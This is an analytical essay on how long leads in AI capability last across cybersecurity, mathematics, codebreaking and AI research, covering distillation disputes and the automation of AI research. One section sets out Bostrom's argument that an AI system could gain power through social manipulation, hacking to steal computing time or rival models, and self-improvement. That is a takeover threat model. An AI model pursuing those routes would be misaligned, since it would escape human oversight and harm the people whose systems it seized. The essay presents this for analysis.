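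*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the American-led frontier. Counting back from August, that would match the frontier before Mythos Preview existed. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well or less often. For someone defending a hospital's computers, when an attacker first gets the ability may matter more than the average score.

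Test scores can also overstate the lead that people can use. CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 and remove the safeguards. Chinese models are also often cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found the DeepSeek model cheaper on five of seven tests, by up to 53%. A buyer with a fixed budget can run more copies of the cheaper model, which makes up for some of the difference in quality on tasks that divide easily. The scores also don't measure how much companies and governments use either country's models.

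### Distillation

Chinese developers have caught up this far with much less computing capacity than their American rivals. American officials attribute much of this progress to distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets worked solutions without having to discover the methods that made the stronger model good. Companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms.

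The congressional report cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from, to harvest outputs from American models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. 观察者网, in its article on the 3% gap, calls the accusation groundless. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

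Even a full record of the fraudulent accounts would not show how much the Chinese models gained from the harvested answers. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same model trained with and without those answers, which only the developers can make. Outsiders have had to look for resemblances between models instead. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not reply to Axios.

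In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every gain in its next model, GLM-5.3, to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. This doesn't settle the dispute, because post-training is where a developer would normally use distilled answers, but it is also where developers let models practise on tasks that a computer can check, without a teacher model.

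The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test in which GLM 5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting security flaws. The bloggers had discovered the flaws themselves, including one at a major American bank. The result suggests that Z.ai added something of its own, because a model that was only distilled should rarely beat its teacher on problems that neither has seen. However, the test had only ten scenarios, so the result could be luck.

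The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. American companies block many requests to build attacks, so a developer that relied on their models would find few examples to copy. By the same reasoning, a model kept private should be hard to match, yet GLM-5.3 came about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. This counts somewhat against distillation as the main explanation, but Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 instead, which was public and scored higher than Mythos Preview on CAISI's security puzzles.

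How long an American lead can last depends partly on whether Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they do, an American company can slow their catching up by keeping its best models private, though it would lose the revenue from selling them. Its American competitors would have to do the same, since Chinese developers need only one public model of similar ability to copy. If Chinese developers can make most of the gains through their own post-training, withholding a model delays them much less.

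## Mathematics and codebreaking, where discoveries can be published or withheld

A developer can keep its best model private and still publish what the model discovers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Anyone who can follow a published proof can use it, so a lead in mathematics can be brief even though AI is far from saturating the subject. A weakness in a code is also a mathematical discovery, but whoever finds one may gain more by keeping it secret.

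### Nine problems in ten still open

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the resulting manuscripts contain solutions to or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that the model settled special cases in another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

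Many of the solved problems were famous. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. One of the results he picked out is a faster way to multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. No method can take fewer than *n*² steps, because the answer has *n*² entries. Before October the best exponent was about 2.37. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, which is still some way above the limit of 2.

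The model got no closer to settling P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) predicts that this will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Fortnow also admits that he badly underestimated AI in 2022, when he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. Less than five years later, models were finding the proofs themselves. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is another reason to be cautious about such predictions. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude failed to prove it in August and improved a bound on a related problem instead. An AI-assisted proof followed in November.

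Extra computing power also still produces results in mathematics, whereas in noughts and crosses it would make no difference. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 for each result in the October release. According to eNCA (2026), OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a single problem in September, about 1,000 times what it had spent on earlier results, and solved it.

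Nobody knows whether there is a ceiling on the rank of elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent solutions, with *x* and *y* both fractions, needed to build all the other such solutions apart from a finite set. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and by 2024 the record had risen only to 29. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, November 2026). In these searches, AI sped up a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

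Mathematicians state rank records as "at least" a number because finding 32 independent solutions proves only that the rank is no lower than 32. An unproven model by Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood predicts that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21, which would mean that a highest rank exists. Record holders have little protection, because they must show the curve and its solutions to claim the record. A rival can then check those by computer and start looking for a curve of rank at least 33.

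### The same discovery in two laboratories

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* yes-or-no variables to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest lists, so each extra variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

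An internal Claude model found a faster method for solving 3-SAT on October 16, 2026, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's manuscript with a similar result is dated October 25, and the company announced it on October 26, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. Anthropic posted its paper a few hours later, early on October 27 UTC.

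OpenAI published first, but Anthropic may have made the discovery first. If OpenAI's model found its proof just before the date on the manuscript, Anthropic was about nine days ahead. OpenAI might instead have had the proof before October 16, but probably not much earlier, because it would probably have included such an important result in the October 6 release. Whichever company was ahead, its lead was probably no more than about ten days.

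Similar tools explain much of this. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) without human input. Leech and colleagues estimate that an ordinary result in OpenAI's October release took between 1 and 20 million. A problem that takes so little computing will probably be solved soon after a laboratory has a strong enough model and thinks to try it. Both companies were bound to try this one, because hundreds of other results depended on the hypothesis.

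The two models could also draw on the same literature. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, from Stephen Cook's 1971 founding paper on hard problems to conference work from 2026. Human researchers reach the same results for the same reason. In 1987, Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved the same major theorem of complexity theory.

It is harder to say whether one laboratory prompted the other. OpenAI's announcement can't have led to Anthropic's discovery, which came ten days earlier. It probably did affect when Anthropic published, since Anthropic's paper mentions OpenAI's result and appeared within hours of the announcement. A rumour of Anthropic's discovery could also have reached OpenAI between October 16 and October 25.

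A rumour had certainly played a part the month before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related equations for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had a breakthrough on August 15, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

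OpenAI's researchers then heard that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and on September 1 they set their new model to work on the remaining ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At the end, 10,000 AI agents were working at once and exchanging messages. After about 88 hours they had a proof that such a point can form. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced the proof 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own results. Buckmaster complained publicly about how OpenAI had come to work on the problem.

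All the explanations apply here. The teams had similar tools, some of them the same. Both relied on earlier work by Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that the AI used. OpenAI learned from the rumour where to spend its money, though the rumour contained no mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge had published nothing when OpenAI started, yet OpenAI had the larger result three weeks after their breakthrough. Secrecy about a method doesn't protect a lead for long if rivals learn that the method exists and can afford to search for it.

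These cases probably make the laboratories look more evenly matched than they are, because ties attract news coverage and a problem that only one company can solve never produces a tie. A better test would be to count how many of OpenAI's 372 problems Anthropic's best model could have solved in early October. Nobody can run that test cleanly now, because the answers are public and a new model may have learned them in training.

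### What the finder of a proof keeps

A published proof gives its finder no lasting lead in knowledge. Everyone else can read it, and if it comes with a Lean version, rivals can check it by computer without trusting the company that wrote it. Others may soon understand it better than the finder does. By October 28, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (linked in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) drew attention to another simple refutation.

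In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as a form of raw research data and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to help examine its refutation.

This result also gives its finder little practical advantage. OpenAI's method takes about 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent and some smaller factors. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent is 0.71*n* for a hundred variables and still 0.63*n* for a trillion. An older method takes about 1.31^*n* steps, which is equivalent to an exponent of 0.39*n*. On these assumptions, the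 older method stays faster until the number of variables has more than 75 digits. Fortnow expects the new algorithm never to beat the programs that engineers already use for such problems.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that some will come once mathematicians understand the new ideas. Those benefits would go to whoever applied the ideas best, because a Chinese chip designer can use a theorem published in San Francisco as freely as an American one can.

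OpenAI has not released the system that found the proofs. Readers can't learn from a proof how a company trained its model, and OpenAI published the prompts and condensed accounts of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow, 2026) suggests that Claude may be weaker than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems, though better at writing them up. If so, OpenAI's lead is in how many new results it can produce next month.

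A company with a comparable model may be able to close that lead cheaply. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, attempting all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, by Leech and colleagues' estimate. Google has also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Several hundred worked proofs are also useful training material for rivals, much like the answers that developers collect through distillation.

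### Keeping a broken code secret

Codebreakers have often kept their mathematical discoveries secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but its lead lasted four years, until Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the method after discovering it independently. In 1974 researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, which they kept secret after talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA). IBM and the NSA had a lead of about sixteen years before academics published the same idea around 1990.

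A secret codebreaking discovery can give its holder power in other areas, which a published theorem rarely does. During the Second World War the British read German naval messages and steered convoys away from submarines. In February 1942 the Germans, unaware of this advantage, added a rotor to the Enigma machines on their Atlantic submarines, and for about ten months the codebreakers could hardly read the traffic.

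In 2026, Anthropic chose to publish a weakness it had found in HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or issued a software update, and the US government wants new schemes because large quantum computers could forge the ones now in common use. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

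Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a scheme's strength cuts that work by far more than half. Breaking a scheme with a strength of 128 bits takes about 2^128 steps. At 64 bits it takes 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it on July 29, the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

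Nobody was using HAWK yet in July, so a finder who kept the weakness secret would have gained nothing then. The secret would have become valuable only if the United States had adopted the scheme and people relied on it. Fixing the weakness would also have been much slower by then. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, a function then used in many signature systems, was weaker than it should have been. The US standards institute has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. A weakness in a scheme that billions of devices use can therefore remain valuable for years after it becomes public, and for longer if only one party knows about it.

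OpenAI and Anthropic have since found weaknesses that they have not published. They told the US government about them and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The companies replied publicly on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

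There is a good case for delaying publication. If a company publishes a weakness before a replacement exists, every attacker learns of it while users can do nothing. Some of the damage is permanent, because a new code can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. But the NSA protects American government systems and also reads foreign communications, so a weakness it learns about early is both a danger and an opportunity.

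The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a rival laboratory has a 5% chance each month of finding a given weakness. The chance that a rival has found it takes more than 13 months to reach 50% if there is one such laboratory, but less than three months if there are five working independently.

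Real laboratories are not independent, which could help or hurt the holder of a secret. Models that learned from the same literature may all miss the same weakness for years, or all find it in the same week. The Exponential Time Hypothesis fits the second pattern. A famous conjecture attracts more searches than an obscure scheme, but the codes that protect banks and armies are just as famous. If an AI system can find a weakness in one of these codes for $100,000, that weakness seems unlikely to stay secret for sixteen years now.

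The holder of a secret also can't tell when its lead has ended. OpenAI learned about Anthropic's refutation of the hypothesis when Anthropic published it. But a foreign agency that found the same weakness in a code would publish nothing, so an American agency might go on believing that only it knew. It would then leave American systems exposed to protect an advantage it no longer had. This risk is a strong reason to start replacing a weak code early, even if the agency doesn't explain why.

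### Software flaws and their repair

A flaw in a program resembles a weakness in a cipher, but maintainers can usually repair it much faster. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with selected partners in April 2026, and its lead was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month, and it did better on at least one set of security puzzles. About four months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks, though it was still less skilled overall.

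The value of a four-month lead depends on how the leader uses it. Suppose its model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and four months later a rival's model finds 700 of them. If the leader reports them all at once and maintainers repair 200 a month, they will have repaired 800 by then. If those repairs are spread evenly across the 1,000 flaws, only 140 of the rival's 700 will still work, though an attacker may need just one. At 50 repairs a month, 560 would still work. Giving maintainers early access can protect them long after the lead has gone, if they work quickly.

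A leader that wants to attack must instead leave the flaws open, and since its own companies and hospitals run much of the same software, they stay exposed too. The NSA reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for more than five years. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. A month later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a repair in March, but the owners of those computers hadn't installed it. The counts of repaired flaws in the example above therefore overstate the protection unless users install repairs as fast as maintainers write them.

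A mathematical proof can show that a program will never fail in a particular way, which leaves even a much stronger model no flaw of that kind to find. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Each proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, and some cover only inputs up to a certain size. Most programs have no such proof, and developers add new code every day, so the laboratory with the strongest model will keep finding flaws before anyone else does.

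## AI research as the domain that could improve all the others

A lead in mathematics or hacking helps mainly within that domain. AI research produces better models, which may be better at everything else, so it is the domain where a single lead looks most likely to be enough. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Amodei's argument that, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

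### Bostrom's six abilities

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that would help an AI system gain power. He argues that a system with one of them, intelligence amplification, could use it to acquire the other five.

| Ability | What it is good for | How it could lead to better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Designing better AI systems | Directly |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against clever opponents | Planning how to attract researchers and funding |
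| Social manipulation | Winning the support of people, companies and states | Persuading AI researchers to help |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money or weapons | Stealing computing time or a rival's model |
| Technology research | Inventing weapons, medicines and machines | Designing better chips |
| Economic productivity | Earning money | Paying for researchers and computers |

Bostrom had a single AI system in mind, but his argument also applies to a company or country that leads in AI research. The argument has four steps. First, AI systems take over AI research. Second, the improvements they make turn them into better researchers, so the leader moves further ahead. Third, the improved systems do better in every domain that still has room for improvement. Fourth, the leader puts them to use before anyone catches up. If all four steps hold, a rival that matches the leader in the other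 five abilities today will soon fall behind.

Some readers of the book replied that intelligence amplification isn't special, because the other abilities can also lead to better AI. Bostrom allowed for this in the case of strategizing. The reply is correct, but some routes are much faster than others. A company that wants to turn money into better AI has to buy chips and hire people, which can take years. Theft is much faster, since a rival who copied the leader's model would have the same ability within days. So even on the most favourable view of intelligence amplification, a leader in AI research also needs to be good enough at hacking to secure itself against its rivals' hackers.

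### How much of the research AI can already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's agents work mostly on code, and increasingly on technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what they write.

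OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day.

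These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Longer tasks also still need supervision. In the six months before the September report, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

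Uneven automation limits the overall gain. If a project needs ten weeks of work and agents do eight of those weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents did their share instantly, it would still take two weeks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time. These tasks are much like the weak links that Jones and Tonetti found in the wider economy.

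The most widely used measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In late 2024, METR had 61 experts attempt seven AI research tasks under the same conditions as AI agents. The agents did better when both had two hours, and the experts did better when both had eight. Two years later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

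An AI system with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on only about half of 27-hour tasks, so people can't rely on it to work alone for that long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the horizon. With a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

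Long horizons are also hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's tests contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. A test of whether models can reproduce published research became too easy even sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models scored about 20% on it in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later.

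The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it whenever a computer confirms its answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all of them weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found no change of pace on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

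Choosing what to try next is another kind of judgement, and the evidence on it is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. A person or a model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the coding agent Claude Opus 4.8 did the programming in every case. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they saw their task, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, with the same time and computing power as the models.

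Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration, so a model that reaches a decent result quickly may still not reach a much better one.

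The experts and models in *TasteVal* also started from a problem that someone else had chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of problem by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. But the answer key was the researchers' opinion, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. *TasteVal* avoids this flaw by scoring results.

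*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) points out that most tests cover software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. The automation of AI research is well under way for programming and running experiments, but the choice of research problems still depends mostly on people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What a six-month lead is worth

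In May, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model was eight months behind the American frontier, so six months is a realistic gap between two rivals. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a follower six months behind is 1.67 doublings back and has about a third of the leader's horizon (2^(−1.67)). When the leader reaches 27 hours, the follower is at 8.5 hours.

A year later both horizons are ten times as long, at 272 and 86 hours. The ratio and the catch-up time are unchanged, but the absolute gap has grown from 18.5 hours to 186. With Ord's formula, the horizons translate into these chances of success:

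| Length of task | Leader now | Follower now | Leader in a year | Follower in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 81% | 52% | 98% | 94% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 11% | 93% | 80% |
| 200 hours | 0.6% | almost 0% | 60% | 20% |

The gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to four on eight-hour tasks but grows from less than one point to 40 on 200-hour tasks. A buyer who needs only short tasks done will soon see little difference between the two, while a laboratory that wants an AI system to run a whole research project will see that difference grow.

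The lead is worth more if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, a six-month lead would be a factor of ten. The second step of the argument is that AI research brings about this acceleration by itself. There are two main objections to it.

### Whether machine design is like chess

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, disputed this in a series of blog posts on the singularity in January 2018. It pointed out that the computing power behind chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially for more than 30 years, while the programs' ratings rose linearly. Perhaps a machine's skill at designing other machines also rises slowly with its intelligence.

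In the mathematical version, the rate at which intelligence grows is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time *T* then grows roughly like *T* log *T*, which rises about twentyfold between *T* = 10 and *T* = 100. Linear growth would give a tenfold rise over the same period, and exponential growth a vastly larger one, so AI would keep improving AI without anything like an explosion.

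The weak point of the comparison is the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds rise exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows how a machine's skill as a designer translates into better machines. The Princeton series acknowledges that nobody can know this for certain, and its main claim is only that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably".

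The exponential growth in time horizons doesn't refute the objection either, because developers have also increased their staff and computing power exponentially. An explosion in the relevant sense would require progress to keep accelerating after those inputs stop growing, and nobody has tested that yet. Under the Princeton formula, a machine would have to square its intelligence to double the pace of progress, for example from 1,000 units to a million. If the pace of AI research has doubled recently and AI is responsible, either AI became enormously more intelligent by this measure or the formula is wrong.

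### Whether experiments will run out of computing power

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a hundredfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are already scarce. For safety reasons, the company restricted where its Astra model could run, and Astra's share of the processors used for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers found other uses for about 85% of the freed capacity that same week. They probably wouldn't have done this if they already had all the computing power they wanted.

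Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per researcher. In the first of two specifications, each 1% rise in the relative price of labour went with 2.58% more computing power per researcher. This percentage is the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a shortage of computing power doesn't stop progress.

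The second specification accounts for the growth of the models. An experiment close to the scale of the best models needs more computing power every year, so Whitfill and Wu divided research computing by training computing to get the number of such experiments a company can run. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

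They repeated both calculations on different data:

| Data | Elasticity with raw computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results of these checks similar to their main results. However, with different computing prices, even the first specification's estimate falls below 1, which again implies that computing power limits progress. The data are also thin. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in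 every year, yet the second specification is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They concede that its estimate could be badly wrong.

The dispute depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. But a fixed ratio only postpones the shortage of compute. To escape it, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs, or at choosing which runs to do. The *TasteVal* results are encouraging for this view, because doubling the efficiency of experiments is as good as doubling the number of chips. Even so, a researcher with perfect judgement would still have to run the experiments whose results nobody can predict, so this source of growth presumably has a limit.

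Anthropic estimated that large gains in staff productivity would speed up AI progress much less than proportionally. According to its estimate, quoted in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, staff had become about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or a 40-fold increase. If the pace rises with a fixed power of research labour, these figures imply a power of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 30%. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argued that making the work 40 times faster would much more than double the pace.

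Later evidence favours Redwood. In the autumn METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the results. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The speed-up is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a rival who watches only the public models may underestimate how fast the leader is advancing.

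Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, reasons in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that research labour has grown much faster than before while computing power has not, so the pace could not have doubled if experiments strictly limited progress. This rules out the most severe version of the objection about scarce computing power, including an elasticity of zero. It doesn't rule out a limit that takes effect later, when AI does ten or a hundred times as much of the work, and Davidson always considered this the most plausible version.

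Outsiders can't fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to leave out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A few pages of text could evidently help a competitor catch up, which suggests that a lead in AI research is easy to lose through leaks and departing staff.

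### Whether progress can speed itself up

Even with enough computing power, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists who study the feedback loop summarise this with the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work the same computers can do, and so how many automated researchers they can run. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1, because each doubling of efficiency allows more research than the next doubling requires, and slows if they are below 1.

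Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI could soon drive accelerating progress from software alone. Tadepalli lists several estimates of the returns, including Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. The lowest central estimate, 0.83, comes from computer chess, which fits the Princeton objection well. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

In a simple example that applies these numbers to a rivalry, two laboratories have the same computers, and AI does all their research. Efficiency first doubles after four months, and research speed is proportional to efficiency. The follower starts from the same point as the leader, six months later, and copies nothing.

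| Returns to software research | Each doubling compared with the one before | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | Leader's advantage six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 2.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | The same | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 2.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 1.89 | 28% shorter | 3.2 times | 15 times |

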